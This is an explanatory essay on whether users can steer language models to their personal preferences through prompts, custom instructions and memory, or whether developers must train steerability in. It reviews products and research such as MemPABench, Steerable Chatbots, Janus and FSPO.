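# Steering frontier language models to personal preferences: whether prompts are enough or steerability must be trained in

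## What it means to steer a model to a user's preferences

Steerability is how reliably a language model's output changes in the way a user asks, and only in that way. It became a research topic because a handful of models serve a very large public with different preferences. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in September 2025, according to an OpenAI count cited in Ziems, Zhao and colleagues' *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Users may want shorter answers, fewer questions, another tone, or other political assumptions. Many assistants let users write standing instructions, and some keep a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers disagree about whether adding these instructions and memories to the prompt is enough to adapt a model, or whether developers have to train it to be steerable.

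A user whose assistant can read her calendar and send messages for her might want terse answers, no visible reasoning, and a chance to approve anything before it is sent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) define preferences like these exactly in *Why Bother Me Again?*. Under their definitions, a terse reply gives the answer or the next action in its first sentence, adds at most one supporting point and ends without a summary. A reply with hidden reasoning contains no paragraph of evidence or deciding factors. At the level of autonomy she wants, the assistant may look things up, write drafts and make routine changes to records alone, but it needs her approval for important changes and for every action that reaches the outside world.

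Suppose she asks the assistant to move a dinner with her sister to another day. Li and colleagues divide what the system must do into acquisition, selection and realisation. Acquisition means turning something she has said or done into knowledge that the system keeps. She may have typed a rule into a settings page, or she may only have complained, two months ago, about a message that went out too early. Selection means choosing the right preference when the assistant has to decide whether to send the message or hold it. The preference has to be current, since people change their minds, and it has to fit the occasion. She might let the assistant write freely to colleagues but still want to see anything addressed to family before it is sent. Realisation means making the reply and the actions follow the preference.

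A system can select the right setting and still fail to realise it in its response. In MemPABench, a test of personal assistants built by Li and colleagues, one model correctly selected hidden reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons in it. In this part of the test, the researchers had given the model the preference and its definition. For five settings, including terseness and hidden reasoning, responses were acceptable in only 60 per cent of the cases where the model had selected the setting correctly, against 95 per cent for the other 25 settings. The gap is wide, though the exact figures depend on what the grader, another language model, counted as terse.

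Whether the model needs training depends partly on the stage at which the system fails. If the assistant never recorded her complaint, better memory software could fix the problem without any change to the model. But if the model had the instruction in its input and still gave three reasons, better memory wouldn't help. Someone would have to word the instruction better, filter the reply before she sees it, or train the model.

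### Kinds of preference

Her wishes for terse answers and hidden reasoning concern style, which also includes tone, formality and reading level. Style is comparatively easy to measure. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) scores reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length with fixed formulas, so the result does not depend on anyone's taste.

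Content preferences concern what an answer discusses or recommends. For example, a user might not eat meat or might dislike horror films. Li and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks of memory and personalisation mostly tested this kind of preference, by checking whether an assistant could recall such facts and use them in an answer.

Her wish to approve messages is an interaction preference, which governs when the assistant asks, acts or makes contact unprompted. Li and colleagues use the term more broadly to include terseness, but their results support separating preferences about actions from those about wording, because models were worse at selecting the right setting for their actions than for the wording of their replies, regardless of their memory system.

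Values and opinions are a fourth kind of preference, and the usual measurements of them are less direct. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) gives a model a few principles that express a trait, such as conscientiousness or political liberalism, and then asks it, yes or no, whether it would make another statement on the same theme. This shows whether the model's professed views have changed, but not whether it would give different advice in a long conversation about a family quarrel. A result for one kind of preference is therefore weak evidence about another, and a claim that models "adapt well" should specify the kind of preference.

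The second distinction, which applies to all four kinds, is between stated and implied preferences. A stated preference is a wish about the model's answers or conduct that the user has put into words, while an implied preference must be inferred from what she does. According to Li and colleagues, users seldom state interaction preferences outright; they correct the assistant, or let a shortcut pass, in sessions that may have little else in common. *PrefIx* (2026), the benchmark from which Li and colleagues adapted their list of preferences, likewise simulates users who express their wishes only implicitly. When a user states a preference, most of the work of acquiring it is already done. If the system misreads an implied preference, the error will carry through to every later answer, however closely the model follows what was inferred.

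### Where steering can act

How developers make these models determines where someone can intervene. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reports that the text used for that model contained sound and unsound reasoning and "a great variety of ideologies and ideas". The resulting base model could therefore answer a question in many ways, many of them useless to the person asking. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

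People cannot score millions of trial answers by hand, so developers collect a smaller number of human judgements and use them to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers as people would. Suppose that 60 in 100 raters prefer the longer of two answers. A reward model that receives the question and the answers, but no information about the rater, learns that longer answers tend to win. An assistant trained against it then grows more long-winded for everybody, including the other 40. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this procedure assumes an "average" human preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

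Post-training shapes a model's default behaviour, which is how it acts without information about the user. It also supplies much of the model's ability to depart from that default on request. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, while the steering came from post-training, and that the base model needed careful prompting even to answer a question.

Once a model is running, the most immediate way to steer it is through its context, all the text it reads before it answers. This includes the system message (standing instructions that the developer, or sometimes the user, places before the conversation), custom instructions from a settings page, notes retrieved from memory, examples of what the user likes, and the conversation so far. Two people with different preferences can use the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and get different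 behaviour because their contexts differ.

Another way to steer a model is to change its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. This is called activation steering, and it leaves the weights unchanged, as *FleetPilot* (2026) explains. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a common method. Researchers record activations from examples that show a behaviour and from examples that show its opposite, which for the user above might be terse and rambling replies. They then subtract the second set's average from the first's to get a direction in the space of activations, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations during later answers pushes those answers towards terseness, though someone has to choose how strongly to apply it.

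Developers can also change the shared weights, which alters the model for everyone. This training can make the model better at being terse when asked, without making all its answers terse. Chang and colleagues tried this on a small scale with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used reinforcement learning to penalise steering error, the distance between the output a user asked for and the output the user received.

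Finally, a developer can train weights for one user, usually as an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The system loads the adapter when that user arrives. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) sorts current personalisation methods into prompting with a user profile, adapters for each user, and activation steering. The last two are more alike than they seem, because steering vectors can also be personal. The system then stores a few vectors for each user instead of a trained adapter.

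Ordinary users can steer a model only by writing better instructions, because the other methods require access to the weights, which usually only the developer has. Miehling and colleagues judge fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and activation steering to be generally more effective than prompting, but they study prompting, partly because most users lack the computing power to retrain a model or any access to its internals. Training still limits what a prompt can do. Ziems and colleagues argue that if the training data omit or stereotype a group, a prompt that asks for that group's perspective may have little to draw on.

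### How the question arose

In February 2023, after users had posted ChatGPT answers that they thought politically biased or offensive, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* The company promised to improve the defaults, so that as many people as possible would find the system useful "out of the box", and to let each user customise the system within limits that society sets. It also warned that customisation without limit could produce sycophantic systems "that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

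With GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI offered developers, and soon ChatGPT users, the system message, in which they could describe the task and how they wanted the model to respond, instead of accepting a fixed verbosity, tone and style. The company admitted in the same announcement that system messages were also the easiest way to "jailbreak" the model, or bypass its restrictions. Text in the context evidently had a strong effect on the model's behaviour, but this does not show that the effect was precise enough for a user with several particular wishes.

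In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues treated the matter more generally, setting out several ways a model could serve people who disagree. A model might present the whole range of reasonable answers, or it might give each answer about as often as a chosen population would. Under steerable pluralism, the model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a group's outlook, and produces a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. They name customisation for users as an important application. They argue that a model pushed so far towards one outlook that it cannot adopt another is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. They acknowledge that somebody must decide which attributes to allow, and that a broad label can produce a caricature of the people it describes.

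In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft of its document on how its models should behave, and a February 2025 update renewed the company's commitment to customisability. Researchers meanwhile began to measure steerability. This seemed necessary because, as the abstract of *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* suggested, models had become much better at following instructions without necessarily becoming more steerable. Instruction-following tests typically check whether a reply meets a requirement, while steerability tests also measure how far the reply moved and what else changed with it. Miehling and colleagues included the model's starting point in their definition, since a model whose default already leans one way has less room to move in that direction and may resist being moved in the other.

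### The positions, and what "enough" could mean

One position is that prompts and context are already enough, because current models do what a user wants when it is stated clearly, so the remaining work is in instructions and memory. Another is that developers must train the shared model to be steerable, because ordinary post-training leaves it with tendencies that a request only partly overrides. A third is that each user needs their own parameters, because neither a paragraph of instructions nor one shared set of weights can capture everything that distinguishes one person from another. One product can combine all three approaches, since a model with a personal adapter still reads a prompt, but the positions differ on which approach is needed to make steering reliable.

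Much of the disagreement is about what "enough" means. It can mean that the model does well on average. This standard is the easiest to meet and to misread, because tests that draw on real conversations contain mostly common requests. Chang and colleagues observe that people often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. A model could handle the common request well and the rare one badly, and still earn a high average.

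"Enough" can also mean good for nearly every user, which an average can hide. If a model satisfies 90 per cent of requests from ten users, each user might have one request in ten fail, which most people would tolerate, or one user might have every request fail while the other nine have no failures. There is reason to expect something closer to the second pattern because, as Li and colleagues argue, a model that falls back on its default makes the same mistake each time for anyone whose wishes differ from that default.

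Under a stricter definition, a steerable model adapts to the user without any effort on the user's part. Miehling and colleagues measure one form of effort as a "steering budget", the number of statements added to the prompt to push the model in a given direction. Two models may show the same behavior after ten statements, even though one of them reached it after two. Many people will write a sentence about how they want to be answered, but few will write ten or keep revising them as their wishes change. Some will write none, so the assistant has to rely on their corrections and complaints alone. The case for prompting is strongest when a user has stated a wish and the measure is average success. It weakens as the standard shifts towards users who have unusual wishes and never state them.

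## The case that prompts and context are already enough

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on all the text before it. If x is a user's question, c the rest of the context and θ the model's weights, the model draws its answer y from a distribution P(y | x, c; θ). Training changes θ, whereas a standing instruction changes c. People who think prompts are enough believe that a current model has learned from such varied writing, and from so many examples of following instructions, that it can already produce nearly any behaviour a user might want given the right c. They also believe the right c is usually short. On this view, the woman who wants terse replies and the chance to approve her messages needs only two sentences on a settings page, with no change to the weights.

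Her two sentences would take effect at once. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, changes apply immediately across all of a user's chats, and users can edit or delete the text whenever they like. A developer could unload a personal adapter just as quickly, but nobody can read an adapter and delete one outdated preference. Text is also portable. Google's *Make the switch* describes a feature that gives users a prompt to paste into a rival assistant, which then writes a summary of their preferences to paste into Gemini. An adapter can't move between companies this way because weights trained for one model don't fit another.

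Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, which introduced the PrefEval benchmark, that one adaptable chatbot scales better than a separate model for each person. They imagine a user who says he dislikes jazz and later asks what to see in New Orleans. A good assistant would leave out the jazz clubs. Millions of users have millions of such preferences, but with a shared model, the developer has one set of weights to test and update, and each user adds only some text.

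This shows that an adaptable chatbot would be cheaper, but not that one exists. Zhao and colleagues were pessimistic about the models of their time, which mostly ignored an earlier preference unless a prompt drew attention to it. But in short conversations, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised accuracy sharply. This is encouraging for defenders of prompting, because the models evidently had the ability to follow preferences and needed a cue to use it.

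### The controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users write standing instructions, the simplest form of control. ChatGPT accepts up to 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) on its Free and Go plans and up to 5,000 (roughly 800 words) on other plans. OpenAI directs developers who want a similar effect in their own software to the system message, which apparently does much the same job. Claude has account-wide instructions that apply to every conversation and project instructions that apply only within one project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Organisations can also write instructions, which Anthropic says Claude receives with every message sent by anyone in the organisation. Gemini users can save, edit and delete individual instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", according to Google's *Save info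 and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google also introduced custom instructions for Gemini in Google Docs, then extended them to Gmail, Drive, Chat, Sheets and Slides in September 2026.

Presets spare users from writing their own style instructions. ChatGPT offers a default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In OpenAI's example of a user who wants quick advice before a big presentation, Efficient recommends choosing one core message and repeating it, while Cynical ends with a reminder to check your zipper. A personality does not change the model's abilities or safety rules, and OpenAI does not intend it to affect work the user requests, so someone who has chosen Friendly and asks for code should get ordinary code. A saved memory that the user wants serious replies can override the personality, as can a remark in the conversation.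 OpenAI's help page does not explain how a personality is supplied to the model, but it behaves as it would if it were more text in the context.

OpenAI added finer tone settings to ChatGPT in December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. Users can ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines some of these settings quite strictly. Turning warmth down should make the tone more neutral but "keep the same response length and completeness", which amounts to a promise that only the requested trait will change. The page gives a sample reply for each setting but no measurements. Even in the samples, the content changes with the tone. The cooler reply to a user preparing for a job interview recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer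 one mentions neither.

Claude's presets are called styles. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* lists three (Formal, Concise and Explanatory) and describes how users can upload writing samples for Claude to generate others. This suits people who recognize good prose but couldn't list its features.

Memory can supply context that a user never typed into a settings page. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles notes from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which also revises the notes as time passes, so that a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record of a past trip. Users can read and correct a summary of these notes. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the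 summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it. The claim that users can read and edit their own context is therefore fully true of written instructions but only partly true of memory.

Gemini can draw on even more material. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, the feature of the same name lets users connect Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, and the system then works out whether their instructions, past chats or connected data could help with an answer. MediaPost, citing a Google document, reported that one person's emails and photos can exceed what the model can read at once by orders of magnitude. Software therefore has to select and condense the relevant pieces. Google calls this context packing, and *Building Personal Intelligence* presents it as the technical challenge behind the product.

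Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* acknowledges that the system can draw the wrong conclusion from what it finds. If a user has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course, Gemini might assume that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. Google suggests telling Gemini, "I don't like golf". The example illustrates the case for prompting well, because the photos don't show why he was there and he can correct the mistake in four words. Google says users can also switch Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, or ask for the same reply again without personalisation, which lets them compare the personalised answer with the default.

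### What the laboratories claim, and what OpenAI measured

The companies describe these controls with confidence. OpenAI tells users in *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) that "the more context and direction you provide, the more useful (and consistent) it becomes". Google goes further in *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026), saying that the instructions ensure that Gemini adapts to a user's style, tone and formatting preferences. Both are product announcements, and the companies have an interest in making the controls sound dependable.

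OpenAI has published scores for how well ChatGPT recalls facts about a user, follows preferences from earlier chats and keeps up with the passage of time. In the preference test, a user who has said she is vegetarian might typically ask later for meal preparation ideas, and the system passes if it suggests vegetarian dishes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the success rate on this test as 31.4 per cent for the 2024 system and 71.3 per cent for the 2026 one, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives 55.3 per cent for 2025. Recall of facts rose from 41.5 to 82.8 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

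The share of preferences that ChatGPT followed more than doubled, and OpenAI attributes the gain to a better memory system, with no adapter for any user. This appears to strongly support the view that prompts and context are enough, but OpenAI wrote the test, and no outsider can check how closely it resembles ordinary use. OpenAI's account also does not establish that the same language model ran under all three memory systems, so a better model may explain part of the gain.

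According to OpenAI's page on custom instructions, the company may use what people write there to improve its models, for example by "teaching the model how to adapt its responses to your instructions without overdoing it". So even the simplest prompt-based control depends on a model that OpenAI continues to train for it. Defenders of prompting can accept this, because they claim only that such training has already gone far enough for users to get what they want through prompts. Still, OpenAI's models presumably overapply instructions sometimes, since the company wants to train them not to.

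### Users who struggle to say what they want

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Steerable Chatbots*, arguing that writing good prompts takes skills that many users lack, and that the burden is heaviest at the start, when the assistant has no history to go on. The abstract of an earlier version called lay users "notoriously bad at prompt specification".

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary words leave a lot open, so even a sincerely stated preference can be ambiguous. Bo and colleagues imagine a woman on a low income who asks for a restaurant where she can treat herself. The model suggests a place with a Michelin star. She meant the upper end of what she can afford, and it may not occur to her that the model took the phrase any other way. Similarly, Anthropic advises administrators in organisations to avoid vague instructions such as "be professional"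 and to ask instead for formal English without contractions, slang or emojis.

Defenders of prompting can accept all of this, because in these cases the information never reached the context. In their view, designers should find easier ways to get it there. With a preset, users only have to recognise a tone they like, which is easier than describing one. They don't have to describe anything if a style is built from writing samples or a memory feature picks up their preferences from past chats. An interface can also find out what users prefer, for instance by showing them two answers and letting them choose.

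Activation steering goes further by adjusting the model's activations directly instead of using words. Bo and colleagues write the update as h ← h + d·v, where h is the activations at some layer, v is the steering vector for a preference such as luxury over economy, and d sets the strength. A negative d steers toward the opposite preference. Since d is a single number, a designer can attach it to a slider.

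Activation steering supports the wider claim that users can get what they want without retraining, but it is not prompting. Bo and colleagues could not try it on closed models, and only OpenAI could offer a steering slider for ChatGPT. Users also can't read a steering vector as they can a prompt, because the slider shows them only a number.

### The Steerable Chatbots study

Bo and colleagues first checked that the method worked. They chose five preferences, each with two poles: luxury or budget, hipster or touristy, for adults or for children, morning or evening, and American or Asian food. For each preference, they had GPT-4o write replies that would please users at either pole. They recorded a model's internal states as it processed these replies, and at each layer they trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two sets apart. They used the classifier's weights as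 the steering vector.

They scored the output by comparing it with human-written Yelp reviews. They ran both the chatbot's answer and the reviews through a sentence-embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. They measured the effect of steering as cos(e, e₊) − cos(e, e₋), where e is the embedding of the answer, e₊ and e₋ are the average embeddings of the reviews at each pole, and cos is cosine similarity. An answer gets a positive score for luxury if it is more similar to reviews of expensive places than to reviews of cheap ones. This is a fair measure of what an answer is about, but it can't show whether a recommendation was good.

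The researchers tested five open models, with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, on 30 real user questions, such as one about the best restaurants in San Francisco. In all five, stronger steering moved the responses further toward the intended preference. Text quality declined beyond a certain strength, which differed by model, so the later experiments stayed below it.

They then added a sentence that stated a preference, such as "I am a night owl", to see how prompting and steering combine. The added sentence mostly shifted the results towards the preference it stated. For cost, however, only the largest of the five models, Google's Gemma 2 9B, showed a statistically significant response, and the other four barely changed. This counts against the view that conditioning on context is a general property of language models. It counts less strongly against the claim about frontier models, because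 they are far larger and the one model that responded was the largest tested.

Fourteen people then used Gemma 2 9B through four interfaces, in random order, to choose gifts, plan a holiday, find a restaurant and pick recipes. One was an ordinary chatbot, in which participants could only type. Select added a slider from −100 to 100 that they could move at any time. In Calibrate, participants first compared pairs of answers at different strengths over two or three rounds, and the system settled on a value between them. Learn looked like an ordinary chatbot but adjusted the strength in the background, so that a complaint about expensive gifts moved it towards budget. Participants had rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 before starting, so the researchers could check the answers against those ratings.

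| Interface | Correlation between the user's own rating and the preference expressed in the answers |
|---|---|
| Calibrate | 0.59 |
| Select | 0.46 |
| Learn | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Typing only | 0.11 (not significant) |

The table seems to favour steering over prompting, and Bo and colleagues cautiously draw that conclusion. But a second set of correlations, between the strength of the steering and the preference expressed in the answers, makes it harder to attribute the match to the steering vectors. This correlation was 0.54 for Select but only 0.04, almost zero, for Calibrate, the interface whose answers matched users best. One participant's calibration ended at −75, a strong setting towards budget options, although they wanted something better. They got suitable answers by repeatedly asking for "reputable or designer options", so at least in that case the good match came from prompting.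 Bo and colleagues conclude that prompting remains an effective way for users to regain control when the steering is wrong.

Participants did not rate the steered chatbots significantly higher than the typing-only version for satisfaction, control or how likely they were to use them again. They did expect the steered chatbots to remember their preferences better, and one described the typing-only version as "a random conversation with a stranger". Every participant rated a steered version highest. Six preferred Select, five Learn and three Calibrate. This comparison favors steering, because each person rated three steered versions and only one without steering.

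In interviews, participants said they wanted different things, which explains why no design won. Some wanted to control the settings themselves, and one liked setting a single dimension with the slider and handling the rest in conversation. Another preferred to "just dump my thoughts" and let the system make the adjustments. Learn displayed its running estimate of the user's preference as a percentage, which some found helpful, one ignored and another called "judgy". A participant who disliked the slider's bare number preferred Calibrate, because its questions avoided the problem of "picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". This remark is the study's strongest evidence for interfaces that ask users questions, but it comes from only one person.

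With 14 people, the correlations are imprecise, and Bo and colleagues warn that they compared steering with a weak baseline. The typing-only chatbot gave users no help writing prompts, and the model was small by current standards. The steered versions also differed from the baseline in both how they learned preferences and how they applied them, so the study can't separate the two effects. A fairer test would keep the calibration questions, turn the result into a sentence such as "I prefer mid-priced gifts, nothing showy", and give that sentence to a frontier model. If its answers matched users' preferences as well as the steered chatbots' answers did, the benefit would have come from asking the questions, and prompting would be enough to provide it.

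### What the view has to show

If prompts and context are enough, the remaining failures must come from missing information rather than from the model. Researchers can test this by taking a request where the assistant disappointed its user, adding a clear statement of the preference and when it applies to the context, and running the request again. If the claim is right, the failure will disappear.

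Some failures seem to come from missing or contradictory information in the prompt or context. The golfer's photos came with no stated reason. Anthropic warns that Claude may not reliably follow either of two contradictory instructions, and a human assistant would also need to know which one takes priority. In MemPABench, models picked the right setting almost every time once researchers told them the preference.

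The failures with terseness and hidden reasoning showed, though, that choosing a setting did not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's memory scores don't settle whether having a preference in context is enough. ChatGPT failed to follow the preference in 28.7 per cent of the 2026 tests, but that figure combines cases in which the memory never supplied the preference with cases in which the model had it and didn't act on it. OpenAI could separate the two by recording what was in the context each time.

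The claim that prompts are enough should also count only prompts that an ordinary user would write, or that software could write from what the user has said and done. Without that limit, the claim can't be disproved, because a defender can answer any failure by saying that a better wording would have worked, and nobody can try every wording. If an expert needs fifty attempts to find a sentence that stops the assistant from explaining itself, the model may be steerable in principle, but a user who simply asks for terse answers still won't get them.

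## The case for training one shared model to be steerable

Until late 2025, ChatGPT kept using em dashes even for users who had told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. The request was clear and in the model's context, so missing information can't explain the failure.

People who want to train a shared model to be steerable blame failures like this one on ordinary post-training, which trains the model heavily on one way of behaving and much less on following context that calls for another. They propose changing the shared weights once so that requests in prompts have more effect.

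### Two training objectives

Researchers describe the model as a policy, written π, which is a rule for drawing an answer y to a question x. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score, standard preference training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

max over π of E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(y | x)

The reward doesn't depend on who is asking, and most training still works this way, according to Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The alternative gives each user u a separate reward, r_u, and lets the policy read a description of that user, c_u:

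max over π of E[ r_u(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(y | x, c_u)

The average is now over users as well as questions, but there is still only one set of weights. The description c_u can be a system message, some answers the user has liked, or anything else that fits in the context. Both objectives usually also include a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, that grows as the policy moves away from the model that training started from.

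In the earlier example of 100 raters, 60 prefer long answers and 40 prefer short ones. Suppose each rater gives their favourite length a score of 1, the opposite 0 and a medium-length answer 0.7. On average, long answers score 0.6, short ones 0.4 and medium ones 0.7. The best pooled policy therefore gives everybody a medium-length answer, which is nobody's favourite. A policy that takes c_u as input can give each rater their favourite length and score 1.

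If there is no medium option, the trained model favours the majority's preferred answer by more than the majority's share of users. The usual reward model, called Bradley–Terry, makes the odds that one answer beats another equal to e raised to the difference between their rewards. To match a 60–40 split, the long answer's reward must be higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). If the two answers started out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of a long answer become e^4.05, about 58 to 1. The 40 per cent of users who like short answers then get one less than 2 per cent of the time.

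The argument has a gap, though, because the question x can itself contain an instruction such as "keep it short", and raters who see it will presumably favour short answers. The pooled objective then also teaches the model to follow such instructions. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often training examples contain a stated preference and whether that preference changes which answer wins. If the context never varies, a model can do well in training while ignoring it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, suspected that this had happened to open models, which developers had typically trained with a generic system message such as "You are a helpful assistant". In their early experiments, these models, unlike proprietary ones, failed to adapt to individual system messages.

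### Attribute scores and varied system messages

SteerLM, a recipe from 2023, lets users request a combination of scores for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. Developers first train a model on human ratings to predict these scores, then use it to score the answers in existing datasets. They then fine-tune a language model to produce each answer y from its prompt x and scores a, using the ordinary next-word loss, −log π(y | x, a). *HelpSteer* (2023), from researchers at NVIDIA, applied the recipe to Meta's Llama 2, with a 13-billion-parameter model to predict nine attributes and a 70-billion-parameter model to write the answers.

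This loss trains the model to imitate answers with a given score, but it doesn't check whether a new answer earns the score the user requested. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out this weakness and introduces SteerLM 2.0, in which the trained model writes several answers to each question. Further training moves the model towards the distribution P(y | a, x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(a | x, y) · P(y | x), so an answer gains probability if a scorer finds the requested attributes in it. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a different problem with its own version of SteerLM, which drifted far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned the text low probability. That version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the result may not apply to the original.

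A user can't express a wish to approve messages to family before the assistant sends them with nine scores. Lee and colleagues described preferences in sentences instead. They took about 66,000 instructions from existing datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo invent three sets of preferences for each, starting from examples built from 107 hand-written values concerning style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to suit it. For a question about comparing the lengths of two strings in Python, one system message describes a mentor whose readers know the basics and should see more than one solution.

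The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the resulting 197,000 examples and called the result Janus. For another version they added direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. GPT-4 Turbo had written each rejected answer to the same question under a different system message. That answer could be very good for somebody else, so the model had to use the system message to tell which one was right.

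To find out which part of the data mattered, Lee and colleagues trained four versions of the model and tested them on system messages that were not in the training data. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| One default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Tailored to preferences | 4.01 |
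| Varied messages | Tailored to preferences | 4.17 |

Training on tailored answers raised the grade by 0.13 even when the model never saw the preferences behind them, and showing it the preferences added another 0.16. This is fairly direct evidence that training on varied system messages teaches a model to use them. But the gains are modest, and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training answers and graded the test, which may have favoured models that learned to write like it. It is somewhat reassuring that human raters preferred Janus to Mistral's own instruction-tuned model about 75 per cent of the time.

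Model size made at least as much difference as this training. Without it, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.39 and GPT-4 Turbo 4.35, while the best version of Janus scored 4.24. A defender of prompting could reply that small models need extra training to follow system messages, while large ones have already learned to. Janus also wrote longer answers than the models it was compared with, apparently because its training answers were long. A user who wants terse replies might have to overcome this new default.

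### Learning from a few of each user's choices

Many users won't write a system message but will say which of two answers they like better. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used these choices as the description c_u. At each training step they picked a user, put up to eight of that user's earlier choices in the context, and trained the model to favour the answer the same user had chosen in another pair. They call this meta-learning because the model learns to infer a new user's tastes from a few examples.

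In the version that worked best, the loss for each pair is (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log[ π(y_w | x, c_u) / π_ref(y_w | x, c_u) ] − log[ π(y_l | x, c_u) / π_ref(y_l | x, c_u) ]

Here y_w is the answer the user chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The quantity h measures how much training has raised the probability of y_w relative to y_l. The loss pulls h towards a fixed target, so the model doesn't exaggerate a preference without limit. If two users choose opposite answers to the same question, the model can reach the target for both only by using c_u.

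Singh and colleagues tested this with simulated readers who each wanted film reviews that were positive or negative and brief or long. GPT-4o judged how often each method's reviews beat those of the untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B. With eight examples in the prompt and no training, the win rate was 69.1 per cent, and FSPO raised it to 80.4 per cent. FSPO also raised the win rate from 59.1 to 73.6 per cent for users whose combination of tastes, such as brief and negative, was missing from the training data, so the model had evidently learned more than a fixed list of user types.

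A larger test covered 1,500 simulated people who asked general questions, such as how to find volunteer work.

| Method | Win rate over the untrained model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| Prompting with the user's earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Pooled preference training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Prompting the untrained model with the true description | 90.9% |

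Pooled training beat prompting with examples, so part of FSPO's advantage probably came from practice at giving the kind of answers the judge preferred. Conditioning on the user added another ten points. The last row weakens the case for training, because the untrained model did just as well once it had an accurate description of the person. That result somewhat overstates the case for prompting, since the judge used the same description to decide which answer was better. Still, FSPO seems to have helped mainly by working out what users wanted, which is less useful when they have already said what they want.

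Wang and colleagues doubt that examples in the context reliably provide this information. They studied reward models that read a user's past comparisons and found that the models failed to capture which answer in each comparison the user had preferred. They instead turn the comparisons into temporary weights for that user, which gives up the idea that one set of weights can serve everyone.

### Reinforcement learning on personalised rewards

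FSPO learns from existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, tried reinforcement learning on conversations in which simulated users reveal their preferences without stating them. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that shows where they like to eat. A later question tests whether the model can use that information.

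Training began by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on example answers. The model then wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer received a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean of the eight rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Four-fifths of the questions were multiple choice, with four reasonable options of which only one suited the user. For the rest, three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged whether a free-form answer reflected the user's recorded preference.

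The small trained model got 53.8 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right and 56.0 per cent of the open ones. GPT-5-Chat, a far more capable model in general, scored 45.6 and 46.2 per cent. But GPT-5-Chat had only a prompt, while the small model was trained on thousands of similar items that GPT-5 had generated. The comparison shows that training can improve a small model's ability to infer preferences in conversations like these. It is only weak evidence about explicit requests, such as to avoid em dashes or be terse, because the users in the test seldom said outright what they wanted.

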